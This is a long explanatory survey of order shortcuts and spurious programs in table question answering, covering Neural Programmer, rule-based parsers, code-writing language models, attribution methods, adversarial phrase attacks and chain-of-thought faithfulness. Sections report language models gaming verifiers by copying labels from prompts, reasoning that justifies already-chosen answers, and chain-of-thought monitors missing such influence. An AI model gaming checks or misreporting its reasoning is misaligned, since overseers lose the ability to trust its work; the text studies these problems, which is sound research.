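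### Language models rewarded for the final answer

Many language models now learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of answer-only supervision. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer against a reference or runs tests on it, and training makes successful responses more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), most open reasoning models depend on this method. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that when only the answer is rewarded, every path to it earns the same reward, so a model could guess first and invent a justification afterwards.

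*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often responses with correct final answers contained at least one logically invalid step. Across three models on a set of mathematics problems, 20–40% of correct responses were flawed in this way, according to a language-model judge. The judge was fairly reliable, though about 15% of the responses it flagged on a separate benchmark were sound.

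These three models were starting points for training, so the figure doesn't show that answer-only reward caused the flaws. The results of training one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are more useful here. Its accuracy rose steadily, while the share of its correct answers that came from flawed solutions stayed at around 30%. The model must therefore have produced more sound solutions, but also more flawed ones that earned a reward.

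Ding and colleagues also read 20 of a larger trained model's correct answers from each of three tests. They found flaws in 4 answers from one mathematics competition, 1 from another, and 10 from a multiple-choice science test. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense, since guessing works better with a short list of options.

A flawed solution is not necessarily a shortcut, however. The model may have made a one-off slip that happened not to matter. Also, unlike Neural Programmer, whose program produces its answer, a language model can write down steps that had little to do with how it reached the answer. The 20–40% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often language models use shortcuts.

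Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers does improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for incorrect reasoning, and p the current share of responses with correct reasoning. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. For a large group, the expected advantage of correct reasoning is

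(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, this is positive, and training makes correct reasoning more common even though nobody checks it.

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the advantage is about +0.70. For the first-row rule on tables that are always sorted, β is 1. If the model's attempts at a real comparison succeed 90% of the time, the advantage falls to about −0.41, and training pushes the model away from comparing. The proof is sound, but it assumes that α exceeds β, which is false when a shortcut always works. If only a share f of the tables have the answer in the top row, β equals f, and training favors comparing once it is correct more often than picking the top row. This is the same condition as in the column argument for Neural Programmer.

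Wen and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly more often after training, again with a language model as judge. This is consistent with the growing number of sound solutions in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but it is harder to explain why the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at 30%. If α and β had stayed the same while p rose, that share should have fallen. One possible explanation is that training also made flawed reasoning more likely to lead to the right answer.

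The closest parallel to a spurious program is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models descriptions of trains and the direction each one travelled, and asked for a general rule such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. The list passes a check that only tests whether each train gets the right direction, because the models could copy the directions from the prompt.

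Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming only the trains and cars and running the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. Among the models they tested, they found such lists in those trained with verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family, and in none of the others. Fictitious tables work in much the same way, by changing the data and rerunning the program.

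That comparison alone can't show the cause, because the models differ in many ways. So they also trained two identical models with different checks. The model whose check covered only the directions increasingly produced answers that failed after renaming, while the model whose check included the renaming did not. This is direct evidence that rewarding correct results can teach a shortcut. But it comes from one kind of puzzle, and the shortcut there was copying labels from the prompt, which is unrelated to the order of the trains.

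## Would a rule-based system make the same mistake?

A rule-based system would not answer the medal question by taking the first row unless somebody had written that rule. If its rules map "most" plus a column name to argmax over that column, and exclude any row labelled "Total", it compares the four gold counts and returns Norway. Its rules don't use row position, so it still returns Norway when the rows are shuffled.

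Neural Programmer also has an exact argmax, and it executes "first" just as exactly. Its mistake was choosing "first", which it had learned to do from examples, so exact execution alone does not prevent the error. *Fortune* (2025), a method for training language models to answer table questions with spreadsheet formulas, lists the separation of planning from calculation as an advantage of formulas. This prevents arithmetic errors, but a spreadsheet executes a formula that points to the top cell just as reliably as one that finds a maximum.

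The two steps can be written separately. Let c(Q, T) be the program that a system chooses for question Q and table T, and let run(p, T) be the result of running program p on that table. The answer is run(c(Q, T), T), and a reordering π can change it in two ways:

- c(Q, π(T)) ≠ c(Q, T), meaning that the system chooses a different program;
- run(p, π(T)) ≠ run(p, T), meaning that the same program gives a different result.

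Row order can change the answer only by changing which operations the system chooses or what those operations return. Neural Programmer's choice of operations never depends on row order, but the result of "first" does. A language model that reads the table before writing code can be affected in both ways.

### What hand-written rules cost

Rules fail on wording their author didn't expect. "Which nation won at most five gold medals?" contains "most" but doesn't ask for a maximum, while "who took home more golds than anyone else?" asks for a maximum without using "most". Column names are even harder to handle with rules, because the tables in WikiTableQuestions have 3,929 different column headings, and the test tables include headings that never occur in training. Pasupat and Liang give the example "what's the venue in 2000?", which needs the Year column even though the word "year" doesn't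 appear. They argue that requiring a trigger word for an operation greatly limits the questions a system can answer.

In their own earlier experiment, Pasupat and Liang found no such loss of accuracy. They restricted their 2015 parser so that it could use an operation only when the question contained one of that operation's trigger words, which they picked by hand from word statistics. For example, "how", "many" and "total" allowed counting. Accuracy on the development questions was 37.1% with the restriction and 37.0% without it.

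The restriction cut the share of questions for which at least one candidate program gave the right answer from 76.7% to 59.4%. Pasupat and Liang attribute the fall to the loss of spurious programs. Trigger words therefore seem to have removed many spurious programs without harming results, at least for a parser that was wrong on most questions. The restriction might have harmed a better parser's results more, because it also removed correct programs, some of which such a parser could have used.

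However, trigger words don't rule out order shortcuts. In Pasupat and Liang's notation, `argmax(Type.Row, Index)` returns the bottom row, and `argmax(Type.Row, λx[Gold.Number.x])` returns the row with the most gold medals. If "most" allows argmax but doesn't specify what to rank the rows by, it allows both programs. They return the same row in any table whose gold counts rise from top to bottom. To prevent the shortcut, a rule has to specify the column as well as the operation.

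A rule-based system can make the same mistake if a programmer writes the shortcut into a rule. A rule that maps "last" to the bottom row is right for "which nation is listed last?" but wrong for a question about Greece's last Olympics if the table isn't in date order. But anyone who reads the rules can find the mistake, and correcting the rule fixes it for every question.

### A hand-written grammar with learned scores

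Pasupat and Liang's parser combines hand-written and learned parts. People wrote the grammar that generates candidate programs, while training sets the scores that decide between them. The probability of a program z is

p(z | Q, T) ∝ exp(θ · φ(Q, T, z)),

where φ is a list of features that the researchers designed and θ holds a learned weight for each feature. One feature, for instance, is present when the question contains "last" and the program contains argmax. When Pasupat and Liang removed the features that link particular words to particular operations and columns, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 17.6%. The learned links therefore did much of the work of choosing a program.

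One group of features marks programs that leave out a column or entry mentioned in the question. This counts against the medal shortcut, because `argmin(Type.Row, Index)` leaves out Gold. Neural Programmer could select the Gold column and then apply an operation that ignored it. Training also sets the weights of these omission features, so they make the shortcut less likely but don't rule it out. Removing the group lowered accuracy only slightly, to 35.9%.

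Training maximises the total probability of all the programs that return the correct answer, which can widen an early lead. Suppose the parser gives 0.3 to a correct comparison, 0.2 to the first-row program, and 0.5 to programs with other answers. On the original medal table, the comparison and the first-row program both return Norway, so their combined probability is 0.5. The training signal for each one's score is p/0.5 − p, where p is its current probability, which gives 0.3 for the comparison and 0.2 for the shortcut. Training raises both scores, with the larger increase going to the program that is already more probable.

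Row order can also affect which program this parser chooses. Unlike Neural Programmer, it runs candidate programs on the table before choosing one, and it discards those that return nothing. If Canada is in the bottom row, a program for "which nation is listed after Canada?" returns an empty list, so the parser has to choose another program. This wouldn't affect the medal question, because the top row always contains something. Pasupat and Liang didn't report a test on shuffled tables, so it isn't known how often their parser relied on position by mistake.

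### Predicting the answer without a program

A model that predicts the answer directly doesn't produce a program to inspect. If it answers Japan after a shuffle, it may have taken the first row, or it may have tried to compare the counts and misread one. *ASTRA* (2026), which proposes another method for answering table questions, notes in its survey of existing methods that answers from text reasoning can depend on the order in which the table is written out.

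Ignoring row order doesn't help a model that can't compare values. The simplest baseline in Pasupat and Liang's 2015 paper scored each cell by properties such as its column and type, without building a program. On the medal table, Norway, Canada and Japan share a column and a type, and the question names none of them, so such features can't distinguish them. The baseline answered 12.7% of the test questions correctly.

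### Language models that write SQL or Python

When a language model writes code, the choice of operation becomes visible again. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, `ORDER BY` sorts the rows and `LIMIT 1` keeps one of them. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) points out that a query result without an explicit ordering is a set, so `LIMIT 1` without `ORDER BY` can return any row. In practice, a database will often return the row it stored first. In Python, the same shortcut is to take row zero of the table.

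The next table shows what four pieces of code return on the original medal table, on the shuffled table with Japan at the top, and on a version of the original in which Canada also has 10 gold medals.

| Code | Original | Shuffled | Canada also has 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT Nation FROM medals LIMIT 1` | usually Norway | usually Japan | usually Norway |
| `df.iloc[0]['Nation']` | Norway | Japan | Norway |
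| `SELECT Nation FROM medals ORDER BY Gold DESC LIMIT 1` | Total | Total | Total |
| `SELECT Nation FROM medals WHERE Nation <> 'Total' ORDER BY Gold DESC LIMIT 1` | Norway | Norway | Norway or Canada |

The last query removes the Total row by its label, which Neural Programmer couldn't do. A language model is also less likely to take the first row as a shortcut, since its training data probably includes many queries that pair "most" with a descending sort, but the mistake is still possible.

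Some systems add rules to the model's instructions. *APEX-SQL* (2026), in which a language model explores a database before answering, includes tips that translate "highest" and "last" into descending order and "lowest" and "first" into ascending order. Another tip is to use `LIMIT` with `ORDER BY` for a single extreme value. These tips are much like trigger words, but the model can fail to follow them, whereas a rule-based system applies its rules every time.

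In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025) had models write queries after seeing only a database's schema, meaning its column names, data types and links between tables. A model that never sees the rows can't base its choice of query on their order. It could still write `LIMIT 1` without a sort, just as Neural Programmer chose "first" without seeing the rows.

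### What exact operations get wrong instead

Ties can make even a sensible query depend on row order. When Norway and Canada both have 10 gold medals, sorting by Gold and keeping one row can return either nation, because SQL doesn't specify which. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* found this problem in all four benchmarks it studied. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal verification to check whether SQL queries are equivalent, discusses a case where the database SQLite swaps two rows that the verifier's model of sorting leaves in place. A rule-based system's answer can therefore depend on row order even though the system compares the medals and doesn't use an order shortcut.

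The question often leaves open how to treat a tie. *ROSE* (2026), a method for grading SQL answers, accepts a query that returns either one of the tied rows or all of them, unless the question or its accompanying notes specify which. One example in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) has several countries tied for the most languages, with 12 each.

The same paper includes a column of fuel-economy figures that the database stores as text, so a query may rank them as text or as numbers. Ranking the medal table's gold counts as text would compare them character by character and put them in the order 7, 4, 22, 10, 1. A query for the largest count would then return Canada, with 7, instead of the country with 22. Row order would not affect this result, so a shuffle test would not reveal the error.

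Missing values cause similar trouble. SQLite treats an empty entry as smaller than any number, so a query for the nation with the fewest medals can return one whose count is unknown. *APEX-SQL* includes filtering out empty entries first in its tips for the model.

Real tables also contain footnote marks, units and summary rows. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models*, print several examples of code by the language model GPT-3.5 that ran without errors and gave wrong answers:

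- To count the seasons in which the motorcycle racer Nicolás Terol won at least 10 races, the code included the Total row, with its 16 wins, and returned 1 instead of 0.
- To count the Dallas Cowboys' championships in the 1970s, it looked for exactly "Dallas Cowboys", missed the entries marked with a dagger, and returned 3 instead of 5.
- To find cars that could reach at least 100 km/h, it searched for the text "100 km/h" instead of comparing speeds, and returned 7 instead of 17.

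The model's instructions included a warning about total rows. A rule-based system would make the same errors unless its author had anticipated these cases, but once the author corrected the rule, the system would not repeat them.

### Text reasoning and code on reordered tables

Liu and colleagues also tested whether executing code protects a model from changes in row order. They had GPT-3.5 answer 837 questions on 421 test tables from WikiTableQuestions in two ways. One was to reason step by step in text, and the other was to run up to five Python commands on the table before answering. They turned off random sampling for these runs and shuffled the rows, swapped rows with columns, or did both.

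| Version of the table | Text reasoning | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.50% | 55.91% |
| Rows shuffled | 52.21% | 47.91% |
| Rows and columns swapped | 51.14% | 12.45% |
| Both changes | 37.51% | 8.96% |

Shuffling the rows reduced the number of correct answers by 61 for text reasoning and by 67 for Python. The difference of six questions out of 837 is too small to show that either method is more robust, but there is no sign that running code helped. The prompt for the Python method included the whole table, so the shuffle could have changed the code the model wrote as well as the code's output. Comparing the code from before and after the shuffle would separate these effects, but the paper reports only accuracy.

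Liu and colleagues kept questions about row position, so some of the lost accuracy doesn't come from mistakes. For one table of buses, the correct answer to "What is the name of the last manufacturer on this chart?" changed from Gillig to New Flyer when the rows moved. Code that correctly read the bottom row would then count as wrong.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Dong and colleagues' filter removed 3.0% of questions as order-dependent, and Zhou and colleagues' removed around 10%. If GPT-3.5 answered these questions about as well as the others before the shuffle and was marked wrong on all of them afterward, these questions would account for about 2 to 6 of the 7 or 8 percentage points lost. So the results show that both methods were sensitive to order, but the drop is a poor estimate of how often either used an order shortcut.

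Swapping rows and columns affected Python code far more than text reasoning. The code reads column names from the top row, so a command that looks up "Position" as a column fails when "Position" has become a row label. A language model reading the table as text can often still interpret the label correctly. Exact operations can therefore be more fragile than text reasoning when the code doesn't allow for a change in layout.

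In another test, Liu and colleagues put the tables into a standard layout, then showed the model only the first three and last three rows of each, while its code still ran on the full table. Accuracy fell from 56.87% to 52.45%. The model could therefore often write useful code without seeing most of the data, although row order still determined which six rows it saw.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but a newer comparison also found that symbolic operations didn't remove order sensitivity. *Beyond Linearization* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods on three random rearrangements of the WikiTableQuestions tables. One method, Table-Critic, applies symbolic operations step by step to produce smaller tables, while another, RoT, reasons through the full table row by row in text. The accuracy of both changed with each rearrangement. Both methods give the table to a language model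 as text, so the table's order can influence the choice of operations. The test doesn't isolate the effect of row order, because the rearrangements moved columns as well as rows.

Kulkarni and colleagues changed facts in the tables instead of moving rows, but their results still help separate the effect of running code from the effect of hiding the data. The first two methods below received the table's contents, while the SQL method received only the schema and some example queries.

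| Model and method | Original facts | Altered facts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step-by-step text | 69.90% | 48.50% | 21.40 |
| GPT-4o, Python | 56.40% | 47.07% | 9.33 |
| GPT-4o, SQL | 71.63% | 68.67% | 2.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step text | 66.46% | 55.75% | 10.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Python | 53.83% | 46.20% | 7.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SQL | 65.29% | 65.13% | 0.16 |

Python reduced the drop for both models, and SQL written without access to the data reduced it much further. This fits the idea that a system is more robust when the part that chooses the operation has no access to the details that change. But the SQL method used a database that the researchers had cleaned and organised, while the Python method started from the original table. The comparison therefore can't show how much of SQL's advantage came from hiding the data and how much from cleaning and organising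 it.

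## How can the shortcut be found by looking inside the model?

Neural Programmer's program for the medal question shows that the model chose "first" instead of "argmax", but not what led to that choice. To find out, Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

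### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Computing the gradient for each word at the actual question can fail to show which words mattered when the model already gives its answer a probability near 1. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 only because of the input.

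Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an uninformative input, called the baseline, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the probability of a particular choice, x is the real input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real question. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so a word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line.

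For Neural Programmer, the baseline was an empty question, made of the padding that fills unused word positions. Mudrakarta and colleagues also set the signals for matches between question and table to zero, but left the table unchanged. The scores therefore measure the difference the question made on that table and leave out anything the model would have done without a question.

The scores have a useful property called completeness. They always add up to the change in output:

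Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

### The scores for the medal question

With an empty question, the model would have used "argmax" in the third step. The next table gives the scores for its choice of "first" with the real question.

| Input | Score for "first" |
|---|---|
| Column-match signal | 1.96 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| most | −0.62 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| which | −0.21 |
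| Column-match marker added to the question | −0.10 |
| the | −0.09 |
| Entry-match signal | 0.00 |

The scores add up to 0.99. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the model must have assigned "first" a probability near 0 with the empty question and near 1 with the real one. The word "gold" and the column-match signal, which marks columns whose names match the question, both raised the probability. Both probably reflect the same fact, that the question names the Gold column.

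"Most" lowered the probability of "first". Mudrakarta and colleagues list the words that typically trigger each operation, and the list for "argmax" contains only "most" and "largest". The model had therefore learned to connect "most" with comparing values, but in this question "gold" and the column match outweighed "most". "Gold" isn't in the list for "first", so its effect may be limited to medal tables or questions much like this one.

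A score of 1.96 isn't a share of the total. The positive scores come to 2.94 and the negative ones to −1.95, and only the difference has to equal the change in probability. A simple case helps to interpret the numbers. If the probability were an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the inputs, each score would be

IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(x′)] × cᵢ / Σ cⱼ,

where cᵢ is the amount that input i adds to the weighted sum. Removing the word "gold" would then leave contributions that almost cancel, since 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, and the model would go back to "argmax". Removing "most" would make "first" even more likely. Neural Programmer isn't this simple, so these are predictions to check by deleting the words and running the model again. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report that check for this question.

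Every word has a score of zero for the second step, "prev", because the model also chose that step when the question was empty. The column names of medal tables typically lead to this choice.

The scores link "gold" to "first", but it takes the definition of "first" to see that the answer depends on position.

### How much of the question does the model need?

For 320 tables, Mudrakarta and colleagues list the model's default program, the one it produces when the question is empty. The third operation is "argmax" or "argmin" for 219 of the tables and "first" or "last" for 98. So for about three in ten tables, the model defaulted to picking a row by position.

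On average, 36.9% of the operations the model selected for real questions matched the default ones. This suggests that the table strongly influenced the model's choices, but a match doesn't prove that the model ignored the question, because the default operation may also be the right one. For example, every default program begins with "reset", which is a sensible start for many questions.

In another test, the researchers ranked words by how often each had the highest score, then deleted all but the top few from every question. The model reached more than half of its final accuracy with only five: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker that the model's preprocessing adds when the question matches a table entry. The medal question contains none of these, so it would lose all seven of its words. However, the model still received the column-match signals, which carry some information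 from the deleted words.

### Attacks built from the scores

If the scores correctly identify the words that affect the program, adding such words to a question should change the model's answer even when they add no meaning. To test this, Mudrakarta and colleagues attached four phrases made of words that trigger operations to the questions, and used two phrases made of low-scoring words as a control. The model's accuracy without any added phrase was 33.5%.

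| Added phrase | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The word "not" is a trigger for "next", "last" and "argmin". If it made the model replace "first" with "last" in the medal program, the answer would change from Norway to Chile, even though the added phrase is only a request for a short reply.

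The four attack phrases together reduced accuracy to 3.3%, apparently because a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with every phrase. The two control phrases together reduced it to 27.1%. The unequal number of phrases exaggerates the difference somewhat, but even the weakest attack phrase alone lowered accuracy more (to 23.5%) than the strongest control phrase did (to 29.5%).

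Mudrakarta and colleagues also deleted words such as "a", "at" and "the" from the questions that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 28.5%, which means the model lost about 15% of its correct answers. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered the operation "next", and without it the model chose a different operation and got the answer wrong. The deleted words also included "only" and "sorted", which can affect a question's meaning, so some of the lost answers may not reflect poor understanding.

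These attacks show that irrelevant words often affected the choice of operation. They don't measure how often the model used an order shortcut, because a program with "argmax" can fail in the same way as one with "first".

The researchers found similar weaknesses in models that answer questions about images and passages. An image model kept over half of its 61.1% accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question, but it kept 44.3% of that accuracy even with empty questions. Three meaningless prefixes together reduced its accuracy to 19%, while three control prefixes reduced it to 46.9%. For passages, attacks that add a misleading sentence failed 63% of the time when the sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

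### How reliable are attribution scores?

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a strange score can come from a faulty model or a faulty attribution method, and that the two are hard to tell apart by experiment. They therefore justified their method, integrated gradients, with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. They proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such uniqueness results fix the class of methods in advance, so they still depend on assumptions.

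Other reasonable methods can assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit for the output of 1 to x₁. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

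A score of zero also doesn't mean that an input is irrelevant. For example, suppose that a model's probability of choosing "first" is

F = ½ + g(m − ½),

where g is 1 if the question contains "gold" and m is 1 if it contains "most", and both are 0 otherwise. The empty question gives 0.5 and the full question gives 1. Integrated gradients assigns a score of 0 to "gold", because its effect is negative on the first half of the path and equally positive on the second. "Most" receives the full 0.5. Yet deleting "gold" from the full question lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5.

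Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result. It concerns methods that satisfy completeness and a second property, linearity, under which the scores for a sum of separate functions of the inputs match the scores for each function alone. Integrated gradients satisfies both. Someone might use the scores to decide whether small changes to an input affect the output. Call the guaranteed chance of detecting a real effect the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of correctly finding no effect the specificity. Then

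specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing does equally well. For instance, a test guaranteed to detect 90% of real effects can't be guaranteed to rule out more than 10% of the inputs that have no effect. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. This is possible because the score depends on the whole path from the baseline, including parts far from the real input.

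The theorem covers the worst case among all models a flexible network could represent, so it doesn't show that the medal scores are wrong. But in experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients was close to random guessing almost everywhere. They recommend changing the input and running the model many times, which takes a lot of computation for large inputs but is easy here. The medal question has seven words, which can be kept or deleted in only 128 ways. The phrase attacks are a test of this type, and they are better evidence than the scores that led to them.

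### Can attribution find a shortcut that researchers planted?

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution on models with a known shortcut. The researchers inserted two artificial words into some training texts so that the order of the two words determined the correct label. Models trained on these texts scored close to 100% on new texts with the shortcut, while models trained on the original texts scored 50%. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the two words ranked highest by attribution that were inserted words. The ranges below cover the datasets they used.

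| Attribution method | LSTM (a recurrent network) | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.75–0.78 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.68–0.87 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Size of the gradient at the input | 0.51–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 |

Both rows for integrated gradients use probabilities, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did. Neural Programmer reads questions with a recurrent network, so the LSTM results are more relevant, and they are fairly good. But integrated gradients with the same padding baseline almost always missed the shortcut in BERT, where a simpler method found it. A researcher who doesn't already know the shortcut can't tell from the scores alone which method to trust.

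Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on models trained to rely on a misleading signal. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to look for, and attribution sometimes indicated reliance on a signal that the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may work even when the signal is unknown.

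Even when attribution has perfect precision, its word scores don't show a model's logic or how its inputs interact, as Bastings and colleagues acknowledge. High scores for both planted words wouldn't show that their order mattered. The same is true of tables. Suppose a model without a readable program answers Norway, and the cells in Norway's row get the highest attribution scores. Norway is in the top row and also has the most gold medals, so either the shortcut or the intended operation could produce those scores.

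Neural Programmer's program is much stronger evidence than the attribution scores because the model runs it to compute its answer. Anyone can run "reset, prev, first, print" on a shuffled table and predict exactly which wrong answer the model will give, which was Japan in the earlier example. That prediction doesn't depend on the choice of baseline or attribution method. The program doesn't explain why the model selected "first", but the attribution scores are useful suggestions about which words to change to find out.

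### Does a language model's written reasoning reveal a shortcut?

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may not come from the written steps, even if they look like a program. For the original medal table, a model might write that Norway has 10 gold medals, more than any other nation. That sentence is true whether the model compared the counts or picked the top row and then justified its choice.

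Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer, by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

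These rates depend on the judge and on which text is judged. An automatic pipeline that combined word patterns with three language models put the overall figure at 82.6% for the same responses. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% for reasoning texts and 0.0% for final answers.

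Most of Young's hints were sentences or tags, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key, but one moved the chosen wrong answer to position A. Only 186 of 5,976 runs switched to that answer, and Young left those runs out of the comparison between hints. A change of order is also harder to test this way, because it adds no text that could be mentioned in the reasoning. The model receives only the new order, with nothing to show that the options were moved.

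It isn't clear whether models generally mention less obvious hints less often. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) cites earlier work in which models mentioned a professor's opinion more often than an answer placed in metadata. Young found the opposite, with models mentioning the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and the metadata 69.9% of the time. The evidence on position is somewhat more direct. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave models worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. A second model that read the reasoning seldom detected the pattern's influence, even though they had told it which position to look for.

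Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. With the names swapped, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200.

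In the first case, the printed reasoning was a comparison of hemispheres. In the second, it was a claim that "south of" had no useful meaning for places on different continents. The order of the names did not appear in either. Across 4,834 pairs, the share with a large, systematic inconsistency of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

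These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest ones. Unlike shuffling a table, swapping the names in this test reverses the correct answer, and the bias it measures is towards yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the different wording might lead a model to recall different facts. They think it more likely that the models justify an answer they have already settled on, partly because some of the bias could be detected in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

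*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that a response may mention a hint while checking its answer without having used it to reach that answer, so counting mentions can mislead in both directions. A written comparison of the medal counts isn't suspect just because it leaves out that Norway is in the top row. The reasoning on a shuffled table with Japan in the top row would be better evidence. If the model used the first-row rule there, it would have to state something false, such as that Japan has the most medals, or compare the counts correctly and then answer Japan anyway.

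Researchers can also test more directly whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that the result depends on where the edit is. On 150 commonsense questions, the effects of corrupting the last step, which stated the answer, and the step before it differed by 54 percentage points. A planted wrong answer misled the model mainly when it was in the final step. A model can therefore seem to follow its reasoning when it is only copying the last line, which would itself be an order shortcut.

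## What happened when table models were given reordered tables?

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran their copy of Neural Programmer on altered versions of the WikiTableQuestions development tables without retraining it, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. They report this under the heading "Row reordering attacks", but they used Pasupat and Liang's fictitious tables, which were made by redrawing the entries of each column, so the facts changed as well as the positions.

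The 10.5-point drop is about 31% of the model's correct answers, or roughly 300 questions. The drop doesn't show how many of those answers came from order shortcuts, because fictitious tables and shuffled rows expose different programs. Two examples from earlier sections show the difference.

| Program | Rows shuffled | Fictitious table |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the first row", for the most gold medals among four nations, with no Total row | Wrong in 18 of 24 orders | Always right |
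| "Of the 1st-place rows, take the one with the longest time", for the last 1st-place finish | Always right | Sometimes wrong |

The medal program still gives the right answer on the fictitious tables because Pasupat and Liang keep a sorted column sorted. The longest-time program still gives the right answer after the shuffle because each time stays beside its venue. The 10.5 points therefore include failures unrelated to row order and leave out order shortcuts that still worked. The test also detects some order shortcuts, for instance in medal tables with a Total row, where the Gold column isn't fully sorted.

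The result is better evidence about spurious programs in general. Neural Programmer's selector uses only a table's column names and its matches with the question. The copies keep the column names and most of the matches, so the model probably chose much the same programs as before. If so, most of the drop should come from programs that gave right answers on the original facts and wrong answers on the new ones. Some of it may come from bad reference answers, since people also had trouble with some of the fictitious tables. The drop is also a net figure, so any questions the model newly got right would offset some of its losses.

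Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial TableQA*, measured lucky answers more directly. They built a set of questions about baseball statistics from 21 templates written by baseball experts, and marked the cells that each answer depends on. Neural Programmer answered 32.4% of the test questions correctly but selected exactly the right cells for only 22.9%. So at least 29% of its right answers (9.5 percentage points) came from the wrong cells. The gap was smaller for Pasupat and Liang's parser, which answered 64.4% correctly and selected the right cells for 58.4%.

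Many of the answers in the baseball data were 0, which a model can easily find in the wrong cell. Cho and colleagues made 0 less common by changing values that didn't affect the correct answers. Neural Programmer's accuracy fell to 31.2% and the parser's to 62.6%. The change affected only 12% of the test set, so if the accuracies cover the whole set, the models lost about 10 and 15 points on the affected questions.

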